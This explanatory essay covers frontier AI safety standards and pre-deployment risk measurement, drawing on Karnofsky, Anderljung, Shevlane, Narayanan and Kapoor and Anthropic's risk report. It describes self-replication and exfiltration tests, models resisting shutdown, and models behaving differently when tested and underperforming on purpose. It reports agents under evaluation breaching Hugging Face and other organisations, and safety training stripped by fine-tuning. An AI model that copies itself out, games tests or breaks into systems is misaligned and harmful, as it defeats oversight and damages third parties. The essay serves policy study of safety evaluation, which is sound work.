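# Safety Standards for Advanced AI: The Case for Measuring Risk Before Deployment

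## What an AI safety standard is and where the idea came from

An AI safety standard is a shared rule for deciding when an AI model needs special precautions or should stay off the market. It has four parts: a test, a threshold, a duty that applies once a model crosses the threshold, and someone who checks. The idea took its present shape in 2023, when researchers, company employees and government officials set out several versions of it within a few months. They had in mind frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, and developers, the companies or other bodies that train them.

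### How a frontier model comes into use

A developer first trains the model on an enormous body of text and computer code to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training can take several months and produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which anyone with suitable computers can run. In post-training, the developer then makes the raw model usable, for instance by training it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Developers test the model throughout this process and afterwards. Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, told US senators in May 2023 that the company spent more than six months on GPT-4 between the end of training and release, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing.

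Employees often use a model before the public can, and this is called internal deployment. "Deployment" on its own, or "release", means giving access to users outside the developer. If the model stays on the developer's servers and customers reach it over the internet, the developer can watch for misuse, tighten the filters or withdraw the model. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download (open weights), it cannot take them back. A release can also happen in stages. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time for capability assessments, then opened it to the public on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*).

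Developers don't write a model's abilities in by hand, so they have to find out what the model can do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper by 24 people from universities, think tanks and AI companies, explains why this is hard. A model's average performance tends to improve smoothly as the developer adds data and computing power, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, can appear quite suddenly. Other researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. The case for testing doesn't depend on sudden jumps, though, because a general-purpose model might do far more tasks than anyone can try, and users keep finding new ones. Users discovered that asking a model to reason step by step makes it much better at some problems. Years after GPT-3 came out, one user found a nonsense string that made it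 malfunction. Giving a model a search engine or a calculator can also make it more capable without changing its weights.

After three more years of work, the way models acquire new capabilities is still "often difficult to predict, even for developers", according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which drew on contributions from over 100 experts. Improvements also come increasingly from post-training, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on the same work. A developer that tested only at the end of initial training would therefore miss a growing share of what its product can do.

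### The four parts, on one example

Suppose the rule is that a model able to copy itself onto rented servers must meet certain security requirements before release.

In Wiblin and Harris's *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023), an interview, Karnofsky, a philanthropic funder who was then advising the testing group ARC Evals, describes the test as a series of steps. The model must find a way to make money, open an account with a server company, rent space, install a copy of itself there, and have the copy earn more. None of these steps requires breaking into anything, and the model could earn the money through ordinary paid piecework online. ARC Evals tried a version of the test on GPT-4 and concluded that, as far as the group could tell, the model could not do it. The group had not yet tried fine-tuning, which here means extra training on the steps where the model failed and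 takes little compute. Someone who stole the model's weights could well do this, so the result did not show that a stolen copy would also fail.

A threshold is a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which a duty applies. Here, to pick an illustrative figure, the threshold might be completing the whole sequence without human help in one attempt out of twenty. A cautious rule-maker would set it lower, perhaps at completing most of the steps, so that the precautions are in place before a model can complete all of them. Rule-makers can also use a stand-in for capability, usually the amount of computing power used in training. Altman told the senators that a computing threshold would be the easiest to write, and that capability thresholds would be harder to write but more accurate.

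In this example the duty is to protect the weights against theft, since a thief could run the model without the developer's filters and have it copy itself. Other rules might require more tests, a narrower release or no release. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), also by Karnofsky, calls this combination of threshold and duty an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, the developer must either have protections Y in place or delay. Companies can adopt such a commitment on their own or regulators can enforce it, so the if-then form does not specify who checks compliance.

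The fourth part of a standard is a checker, who must be someone other than the developer. The checker might be a regulator, a government testing institute or a private auditor, and needs enough access to the model to repeat the test or at least to inspect how the developer ran it. Without an outside checker, the standard is a voluntary commitment, which the developer makes, interprets and can withdraw by itself.

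One answer from Altman at the May 2023 hearing included all four parts. Senator John Kennedy had asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. Altman proposed an agency that would license the most capable systems and could revoke those licences, tests for dangerous capabilities that a model must pass before deployment, and independent audits of whether the model met the stated thresholds. His example of a dangerous capability was a model that could, in SecurityWeek's wording, "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild" (to exfiltrate is to smuggle out, in this case the model's own weights). So the proposal also came from within the industry, though the industry's enthusiasm for it is less certain. Two years later, Altman stressed to the Senate that ill-considered regulation should not slow American AI down, as Fortune (2025) reported.

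### Technical standards and laws

In debates about frontier models, a safety standard is a decision about which test results should hold up a release. It is constantly confused with what engineers call a technical standard, a document in which a committee of experts, working under a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), agrees on definitions, methods of measurement or management procedures. Among technical standards work on AI, Anderljung and colleagues mention the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the European Commission's request that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write standards for trustworthy AI. In July 2026 a network of government AI institutes with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, completed its first guidance on good practice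 in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Such guidance can help two laboratories get comparable results from the same model, but someone still has to decide which result should hold up a release.

A law can adopt either kind of standard. European product law has relied on technical standards since the 1980s. Legislators require, for example, that a product be "sufficiently robust", and a technical standard supplies the specification. Legislators could also make the self-copying rule above binding, including its test and threshold. Until they do, a safety standard has only the force of the agreement behind it.

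### Could it do harm, and would it?

The test in a safety standard can look for two different things. The distinction comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), whose 21 authors included employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper uses "extreme" to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars, or a comparable disruption of the political order.

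A capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something dangerous if someone tried to make it. Shevlane and colleagues list nine capabilities to test for, including attacking computer systems, manipulating people, helping to build weapons, developing other AI systems and "self-proliferation", their name for the self-copying ability. In "Make-me-say", a test that Google DeepMind was developing, the model has to steer an unsuspecting person into saying a particular word. The tester has to try to draw out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. A refusal is weak evidence that the model lacks a capability, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

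An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Testers check whether the model pursues goals nobody gave it, resists being shut down, seeks power or colludes with other AI systems against human interests. They also check whether it resists malicious users, so tests of refusals count as alignment evaluations. Anderljung and colleagues use the term "controllability" for much the same thing.

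Shevlane and colleagues connect the two with a rule of thumb that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. To release such a model, a developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence of alignment. In the self-copying example, a model that cannot copy itself even with expert help needs no further assurance about that risk. If a model can copy itself, securing the weights protects against the thief, but the developer also has to know whether the model would start copying itself without being asked.

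That second question is much harder, as Shevlane and colleagues expected. A model may tell a tester that it does not mind being shut down, but its answer is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent it. Worse, some models can now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour to suit, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, AAP's press release for the 2026 report. Capability thresholds have this problem too, since a model could underperform on purpose, but testers can try to counter that with better elicitation. For alignment, it is not clear what a sufficient test would be.

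### The proposals of 2023

A May 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues dealt mostly with testing. They wanted developers to test smaller models before a big training run, then test the large model during training, before release and after it. They thought a highly capable model might need evaluation even before internal use, such as helping the developer's own engineers write code.

Anderljung and colleagues proposed a scheme for the rest in July. They saw three problems that ordinary product regulation handles badly. Dangerous capabilities can arise without anyone noticing, safeguards on a released model tend to fail, and copies of a model spread. They had a recent example of the third problem in Meta's LLaMa model. Meta offered researchers access to its weights in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them on public websites. A rule that only punishes developers afterwards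 comes too late if a mistake can become irreversible that quickly.

Their minimum was four standards. Developers should assess the risks thoroughly before deployment, using evaluations of both dangerous capabilities and controllability. Outside experts should scrutinise the model. The assessed risk should determine whether and how the developer releases it, under a protocol that is the same for everyone. After release, developers should keep watching for new information and repeat the assessment when it arrives. For the protocol they sketched four levels:

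| What the assessment finds | An example of such a model | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school questions about biology | Releases it with no extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that reads and summarises scientific literature as well as a person, without new insights of its own | Keeps the weights from high-risk parties and monitors closely, for perhaps 12 months |
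| Some severe risks, but also safe uses | An assistant that helps to create vaccines but could also predict pathogens that escape them | Adds safeguards such as identity checks on customers and limits on fine-tuning, and tests them rigorously |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reduce with enough confidence | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Does not release it, secures it against theft and considers deleting it |

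Under the proposed monitoring, developers might repeat a light version of the assessment every three months, and they should be able to withdraw a model at short notice. They can't do this once the model's weights are public, so Anderljung and colleagues, who otherwise thought well of open release, wanted developers to hold back the weights of potentially dangerous models until release looked safe enough.

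They were more hesitant about enforcement. They thought self-regulation would probably not be enough and discussed fines and licences, but they reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and warned that premature rules could lock in bad tests or entrench the largest companies. They also conceded that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a regulator to use. The table has the same weakness, because its bottom row depends on "enough confidence" and nobody had put a number on it. They could point to agreement in principle, citing a survey in which 98% of 51 experts at least somewhat agreed that leading AI companies should assess risks and test for dangerous capabilities before deployment. The sample was small, though, and agreeing didn't commit the respondents to anything.

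In October 2023, days before hosting an international summit on AI safety, the British government took up much of this in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which describes nine processes, from protecting model weights to labelling AI-generated material. The most relevant here is "responsible capability scaling". A developer would set risk thresholds in advance and commit to particular protections at each. It would then assess the residual risk, the risk left with those protections in place, and be ready to pause if the protections were missing. The officials wanted thresholds concrete enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. They admitted that the science of evaluation was too young to rely on evaluations alone, and suggested adding deliberately low buffer thresholds to compensate.

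They also stated that the government was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination" of these policies. The list included tests, thresholds and duties, and it recommended outside verification, but no developer had to submit to any of these. Three years later, British lawmakers were still asking for binding requirements. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, has a chapter on ten gaps in the country's approach. The missing measures include legal powers to get access to models, independent verification of developers' safety claims, safety evidence before release, and the power to stop.

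## The argument for measuring risk before release

Holden Karnofsky argued for safety standards in July 2023, in the interview that Wiblin and Harris published. He said that people can agree developers should measure the risks of AI, whichever risk worries them most. In his view, nobody should "unwittingly deploy" a system that carries a lot of risk, and a developer that goes ahead should at least have made "a deliberate informed decision to do so". Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and he has worked there full-time since January 2025.

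The demand is modest because it only requires developers to measure a model's risks before release. A developer could meet it by testing its model, finding that it could help someone build a biological weapon, and releasing it anyway. Karnofsky wanted a full system of standards to require much more. For instance, he thought early signs of danger in one model should stop the developer from training a bigger one. But he expected almost everyone to accept the minimal version.

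He was talking, not writing a proof. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Some severe dangers do not show in ordinary commercial use.
2. Progress may be too fast for people to learn from harm as it happens.
3. Developers cannot undo some releases.
4. Testers can detect a danger before it does harm.
5. People who disagree about which risk matters can still agree on measuring.

The rival policy is trial and error. Societies handle most new products this way, releasing them and fixing problems as they appear. Trial and error fails if a danger stays hidden until it is catastrophic, if new dangers arrive before anyone has dealt with the old ones, or if nobody can withdraw the product. Any one of these would be enough, so a defender of trial and error has to rebut all three. Advocates of standards, in turn, must show that the risks can be detected, because requiring a measurement is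 pointless if nobody can make it. They also need political agreement to get a rule adopted, although the rule could be sound without it.

### Dangers that customers don't notice

An assistant that insults its users or writes broken code loses sales, so its developer will fix it without being told to by a regulator. For this reason, Karnofsky was less keen on supporting alignment research that companies need for a commercial product anyway, and cared about the problems that companies would not solve just to increase sales.

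Biological weapons are the simplest case. Hardly any customers ask for help making one, so a model could have the ability for a long time without prompting complaints, and the first user to discover it might be someone who wants to build a weapon. Misalignment is even harder to detect. Karnofsky described a developer that trains a model by rewarding good work. The resulting model might do what people meant, or it might have aims of its own and cooperate only because it is too weak to achieve them any other way. Customers would be equally happy with either. He also pointed out that testing one copy is a poor guide to what 10,000 copies could do together.

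There is some evidence for the weapons case. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not show that the models would give this help, but the companies would not have learned of the possibility from their sales figures.

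On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that during an evaluation its models had broken into Hugging Face, which runs a large online repository of AI technology, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. OpenAI's agents had also got into other companies' systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By the end of July Anthropic had revealed that its models had breached three organisations, as Mousicos (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*.

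These incidents leave little doubt that current models can break into real companies. They are weaker evidence that ordinary use would have missed the danger. The models were undergoing security evaluations, in which testers create situations that few customers would, and nobody knows how long the same behaviour would have taken to appear in paid work. The incidents also complicate the case for more testing, because the tests themselves caused the damage. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the incidents at those three companies involved the same vendor. A standard that requires dangerous tests should therefore also require a secure place to run them.

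Some dangers, however, appear only in use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, stress this point in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did, and think mostly familiar policies can cope with it. They complain that safety research concentrates on what models can do, while researchers know strikingly little about how malicious people actually use them. Testing before release therefore cannot replace monitoring afterwards. This does not refute Karnofsky's premise, because his argument depends only on some severe dangers being invisible to customers.

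### Learning from harm as it happens

Karnofsky is "very sympathetic" to people who would rather adapt to problems as they come up, and he thinks they are usually right. His argument for making an exception for AI depends on speed. If he thought adapting would work for AI, he would be tempted to work on something else, and most attempts to anticipate the future don't interest him.

Suppose AI systems become able to do roughly what human researchers do, including AI research. Even if they are no cleverer than the best people, a developer can copy them, unlike its human staff. The copies look for ways to run more cheaply, the developer uses the savings to run more copies, and the research workforce grows faster than any human workforce could. Karnofsky pictured months or years, rather than days, between systems near the human level and systems that advance science and technology very fast.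 He did not claim to know when this would start, and said in 2023 that it might be thirty years away or only a few.

"May be too fast" is a hard claim to refute, and critics can fairly ask what would count against it. Narayanan and Kapoor object to putting probabilities on such scenarios at all. Insurers can price car accidents because there have been so many. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes or a precise model of how one would unfold, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good objection to precise forecasts but a weaker one to taking precautions, since someone who cannot say how likely the fast scenario is cannot dismiss it either.

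Bengio and colleagues report that, in the year to early 2026, the coding tasks AI agents could reliably complete grew from those that take a programmer under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour. The Hugging Face incident is a small test of whether companies and governments can react in time to such rapid progress. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, Axios reported. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and the people on call decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI told the public 24 days after the alert and published a technical account five weeks after that.

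That is slow given how quickly software works, but people did adapt. OpenAI shut away the most capable of the models, and Anthropic disclosed breaches of its own soon afterwards. The episode shows that competent people can misjudge a warning when they see it, but it is not an example of Karnofsky's premise, which is about one danger arriving before anyone has learned from the last.

Rapid AI progress makes it dangerous to act early as well as to wait, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes in slowly, so a government that acts now may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate how an early rule could go wrong with a law that declares all uses of AI in insurance "high-risk". Some of those uses decide whether a customer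 gets paid, while others just turn scanned letters into text. The text tools would then carry burdens meant for the payment decisions, and new products that nobody had thought of would be put in whichever existing category was closest.

A duty to measure risk partly solves this problem, because it produces the evidence that legislators lack. California's 2025 law on frontier AI has this purpose, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report. The law lets companies design their own precautions, but it requires them to disclose the evidence behind those precautions and gives public bodies powers to check. The report also notes that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed, such as models exploiting unknown software flaws, are now documented.

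This solution is only partial, since a premature rule can also lock in a bad test, as Anderljung and colleagues warned. Karnofsky was also wary in 2023, having concluded after some months of working on the details that nobody was ready for a prescriptive standard. He suggested that companies begin by setting out which tests they run, when they run them, and how they would know that a model had become too dangerous to scale up. This approach does little harm if it turns out to be mistaken, but it loses much of the value of a common standard because each company would choose its own test.

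### Releases that nobody can take back

Open-weight models are the clearest case of an irreversible release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the think tank CFG, says they have "no undo button". Suppose people discover a dangerous ability three months after release that the developer had missed. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can stop the damage at that point. After the Hugging Face breach, for instance, OpenAI "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the unreleased prototype, Fortune (2026) reported. If the weights are public, the damage continues until defences catch up or the model is too old to matter.

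A developer's safeguards can be removed after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments that did this. One group of researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model whose weights Meta had published, with less than $200 of computing. Another group did something similar with only about a hundred training examples. A third removed the protections of a closed model through the fine-tuning service that its developer sold to customers, so the weakness isn't limited to open-weight models. But a company can shut down a fine-tuning service, while it can't make people who have downloaded a model install an update.

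A test of an open-weight model therefore has to cover much more than the model as its developer releases it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists testing for worst-case misuse before release, including deliberate retraining for harm, among its priorities. Testers cannot try tools and training methods that nobody has invented yet, so they have to allow a margin for error instead. Developers can also remove dangerous material, such as virology papers, from the training data, so that there is less for anyone to bring back later. Bengio and colleagues consider this promising for broad fields of knowledge and less so for narrow behaviours. Attempts to make a finished model forget what it has learned have proved much less robust.

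So far the feared disasters have not happened. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and advised the government to build its ability to monitor them and to act later if necessary. Early in 2026 *Beyond the Binary* reported no widespread catastrophic misuse, though it warned against taking this as evidence of safety. That warning is too strong, because years of open release without catastrophe are decent evidence about the models people have already downloaded, though poor evidence about the next one if it can do things its predecessors could not.

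A more serious objection is that holding back one model may achieve little. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up from May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most. If a rival will publish an equivalent model a few months later, publishing now adds only a few months' worth of harm, even though the release is permanent. Each developer can say this about the others, which is a problem of competition between developers. Withholding open models also deprives outside researchers of models they need to study AI risks. And if the world relies on two or three closed models, it shares their weaknesses, much as worms once spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

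None of this weakens the case for measuring. If anything, gathering information beforehand is most valuable when a decision can't be reversed. The objection concerns what to do after a bad result, and there CFG is stricter than Karnofsky's minimal demand. It would have developers release a model openly only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks.

### Finding the danger first

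Testers can study what might lead to a disaster before one happens, as the self-copying test on GPT-4 showed. Karnofsky was especially keen on deliberately creating a harmless version of the feared problem. Cancer researchers give mice cancer in order to study it. Similarly, he suggested, researchers could train a model that deceives people whenever it expects to get away with it, but is too weak to do harm, and then see which methods expose or correct the deception.

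Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any of this measures *risk*. They draw on the scholars Marchant and Stevens, who distinguish four ways of governing a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution come before harm, liability comes after it, and resilience means preparing in advance to absorb harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience. They agree with Marchant and Stevens that risk analysis and precaution suit AI badly, because its risks are so hard to determine before deployment.

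Kapoor and Narayanan again use the example of biological weapons. A model may explain how to make a pathogen, but the attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill learned only in a laboratory. They would put the defences at these points, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. Such defences work whichever model the attacker uses, and even if he uses none. Their precedent is computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, society built better browsers and operating systems, fixed flaws faster and paid people to report new ones, rather than rationing computers. Automated tools for finding flaws have outperformed people for years, are free to download, and are now used mostly by defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was rough, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are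 badly defended today.

Kapoor and Narayanan are right that a model's capabilities do not by themselves determine how much harm it does. That also depends on who uses it and what defenses they face, which laboratory tests cannot settle. But resilience requires testing too, because a hospital cannot prepare for an ability that nobody knows exists. Kapoor and Narayanan come close to saying this when they accept that evaluations before deployment, done well, could give defenders more time. So the disagreement is less about whether to test models before release than about whether a bad result should stop the release.

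Karnofsky's later comments do more damage to the premise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 essay explaining a revision of Anthropic's rules, he wrote that he and his collaborators had probably overestimated how much the world would learn about risk from capability tests. They had imagined a line that a model would visibly cross, but found a "grey zone" instead. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on a stricter tier of safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from one of its models was low. Over nine months later, after much more work, including a randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

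The premise therefore holds, but in a weaker form than first stated. Early on, a test can show that a model is too incapable to be dangerous, provided the testers have tried hard enough to draw out its abilities. Beyond that point, there is a wide range of capability in which tests show neither safety nor danger. Even a clear warning may not be enough. On 27 June, the tool detected the agents and raised an alert, but the staff let them continue. An inconclusive result is still useful for Karnofsky's minimal demand, because a developer that knows it can't rule out a danger is no longer deploying unwittingly.

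### Agreeing to measure without agreeing on the risk

Karnofsky worries most about misaligned AI, but in the interview he also named misuse, the concentration of power in bad hands and the possible mistreatment of digital minds. He thought people with any of these worries could support standards. Later in 2023 he wrote that even people who don't share his estimates of risk should be able to support an if-then commitment to pause. That passage resurfaced in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

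People who disagree about how dangerous AI models are can still agree now to a rule that models must pass a risk test before release. Those who think the danger is mostly imaginary expect models to pass, so the only expense they expect is the test itself. Those who think the danger is real expect the rule to restrict dangerous models. This works as long as both groups trust the test and accept the threshold. A sceptic who expects false alarms will not agree to the rule, and neither will a pessimist who expects the model to fool the testers.

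Measuring risk also requires choosing which risks to measure. A test of whether a model can help with pathogens is of very little use to someone who fears misaligned AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's main concerns include both business practices that widen inequality and the undermining of democracy, and no test before release is likely to detect either. They doubt that people who see AI as a normal technology and people who think superintelligence is near can generally compromise on policy. Publishing a model's weights, for instance, makes society more resilient on the first view but is reckless on the second. Yet they consider better transparency, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers helpful on any view.

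The record since 2023 supports about half of the premise. People agree readily enough to measure risk, but they have not agreed to stop when the results are bad. Kapoor and Narayanan report that both camps support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, and they rank voluntary evaluation before deployment among the milder interventions. They think an intervention needs more justification the more it rests on harm that has not yet occurred, burdens people other than the wrongdoer, or bypasses normal lawmaking. By those criteria, a duty to test is fairly easy to justify, and a power to block releases is harder. In comments from May 2026, they had still seen no concrete federal action in the United States, even on the points of agreement, and Karnofsky wrote that there was much less political will than he had hoped for slowing AI down as far as safety requires.

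### Making safety pay

*Requiring* measurement would also give companies a financial reason to work on safety, even if progress isn't explosive and releases can be reversed. If a developer may sell a model only after it passes a test, every week of delay costs revenue. The developer therefore has as much reason to spend money on showing that the model is safe as on making it safe. Karnofsky contrasted this with a world in which people work on safety "out of the goodness of their heart, or just for a salary". He had in mind the drug companies, which have become expert at running trials because regulators require them. He thought that even a temporary scheme among the leading AI companies would be worthwhile, because it would change their priorities for a few years.

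The best evidence that a rule can get safety work done comes from a weaker version of the mechanism, Anthropic's scaling policy, which was voluntary and put mostly embarrassment at stake. Even so, Karnofsky credits it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Part of this work was research on filters, which the company's scientists took up largely because the policy created pressure for it. Much of the rest fell to engineers, who had to build the filters into the product and keep them cheap to run, and to other staff, who dealt with customers whose innocent requests had been blocked or made sure that partner companies ran the same filters. The work required cooperation from people with other priorities, and a written goal gave them a reason to help. This is one insider's account of one company, and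 he isn't certain that the result was worth the effort.

Karnofsky attached the condition "if the tests are good" to the argument in 2023. A company that must pass a test that measures the wrong thing will spend its money getting good at that test, and people who think a requirement is unreasonable will do only what it literally says. Something like this may have happened with Anthropic's computer security. To protect its model weights, the company put a lot of work into limiting how much data can leave its network. Karnofsky thinks that was a reasonable bet, but he worries that it took priority over duller improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack.

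The incentive can also fail when a test measures the right risk but triggers a requirement the company cannot meet. The next tier of Anthropic's old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this within about two years without halting development or nearly halting it. The urgency that had driven the earlier work disappeared. Staff could gamble on long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. Meanwhile, he wrote, the assessment of risk came under "distortive pressure". When a company's own employees run a test, and one possible result would impose a requirement the company cannot meet, they have a strong motive not to find that result.

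## What measuring risk involves and how far the results can be trusted

An incentive to find a convenient result does the most harm when a measurement requires judgement. Measuring an AI model's risk requires a lot of judgement, because a test score is only one part of the estimate.

Safety engineers define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) starts from this definition and goes through the usual stages of risk management in order, from deciding what to include to reducing risks that are too high. It identifies unsolved problems at every stage. Some exist because the science is missing, some because AI companies have developed practices that conflict with those of older industries, and others because too few follow practices that everyone agrees on.

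For a danger such as biological weapons, the work has five steps:

1. Describe how the harm would come about: who would attack, with what, and which of the attacker's difficulties a model could remove.
2. Test whether the model can remove them, using harmless tasks that need similar skills.
3. Draw out the most the model can do, for example by switching off its refusals, giving it tools and letting it try several times.
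4. Test the safeguards by having skilled people try to get around them.
5. Estimate how likely an attack is with the model and its safeguards in place, and how much damage it would do.

Older industries can measure risk using a short list of harms. Karnofsky (2024) pointed out in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission quantifies the risk of accidents that would damage a reactor's core and release radioactivity, and that drug companies measure health effects that they define before a study begins. No such list exists for a general-purpose model. There are also no past disasters to count, and nobody can study a dangerous model until somebody has built one. Karnofsky thought that well-grounded answers might arrive only when the risk was already significant.

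### A capability is not yet a risk

On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of whether models could break into a company network on their own. Its researchers built the network for the test and left no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests, and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model used as the control, failed every time.

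Few measurements of AI are this clear, but it still measures capability rather than risk. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the researchers had disabled the models' safeguards, so the results do not reflect how the models perform for the public. Estimating the risk would also require knowing how often the safeguards fail, how many people want to attack companies, what those people could already do, and how quickly a company would notice them. The gap between score and risk is wider in biology, because someone has to carry out the model's advice by hand in a laboratory.

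### One company's estimate, step by step

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers all five steps for one concern, that a model might help people with modest resources make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company concentrates on diseases that could cause a pandemic. It expects such a project to take months, and a novice to need dozens of answers spread over weeks. That assumption later determines which safeguard failures count as serious.

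For the capability step, Anthropic compares the strongest models it offers with standard protections to the strongest it offers only with extra protections. The scores in each column come from several models because the company did not run every test on its newest one.

| Test | Models with standard protections | Models with extra protections |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, compared with people who had only the internet | 1.7 times their score | 2.53 times their score (threshold: 2.8) |
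| A long virology task, scored from 0 to 1 | 0.635 | 0.912 (threshold: 0.8) |
| Virology questions with images, on which human experts score 22.1% | 39.7% | 48.3% |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory work | Below people on all four, though close on three | Above people on all four |

The planning trial comes closest to the real-world worry. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). ("Uplift" is the extra help a model gives.) One group could use only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans.

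People with only the internet scored 25%, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, give or take 13 points. The threshold of 2.8 times the internet-only score is 70%, which is within that margin, so the trial was too small to show whether the model had crossed it. Every participant also made critical errors in the plan. Anthropic still switched on the extra protections for this model in May 2025, since the trial had at least given it reason to doubt that the model was below the threshold. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reviewed seven companies in July 2025 and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

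The main extra protection is a set of filters that scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new "universal jailbreak", a trick that gets past the filters on a wide range of forbidden questions, and more than 100 people a month have been trying to find one. As of February 2026, the company knew of none that had circulated publicly since the launch, but those people had reported privately took longer to fix than it had hoped.

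The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. Roughly 50,000 people had that access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic published its February assessment during this period. Testing how well a filter resists attack is of little use on a platform where nobody has switched it on, and a bounty for breaking the filter gives nobody a reason to check whether it is running.

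For severity, Anthropic cites estimates that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. For likelihood, it notes that chemical and biological attacks have been rare and have caused few casualties, and that AI could make them more likely by an amount that nobody can measure well. It concludes that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk is "very low but not negligible". It applies this conclusion both to the risk its models add to that from rivals' models and to the risk if the whole industry worked as Anthropic does.

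The first four steps produce numbers, but the last produces a phrase, and a reader who accepts every score in the table could still reasonably replace that phrase with "low" or "moderate". Outside review is most useful at this last step. METR (2026), the testing group formerly called ARC Evals, has reviewed a different part of the same document, the section on AI that automates research, with access to some unpublished material. It did not think the report adequately supported Anthropic's conclusion that this risk was very low, and it had "a number of significant issues" with the report's analytical rigour.

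### What happened when novices went into the laboratory

When Anthropic (2026) announced the latest version of its safety policy, it said that it had supported an extensive trial in a working laboratory and that the results remained ambiguous. Karnofsky had mentioned a randomised trial whose results were still to come. Neither he nor the company named the trial. The largest published trial of this kind came out in the same month, but it may not be the one they meant, because the paper is dated six days before Karnofsky wrote.

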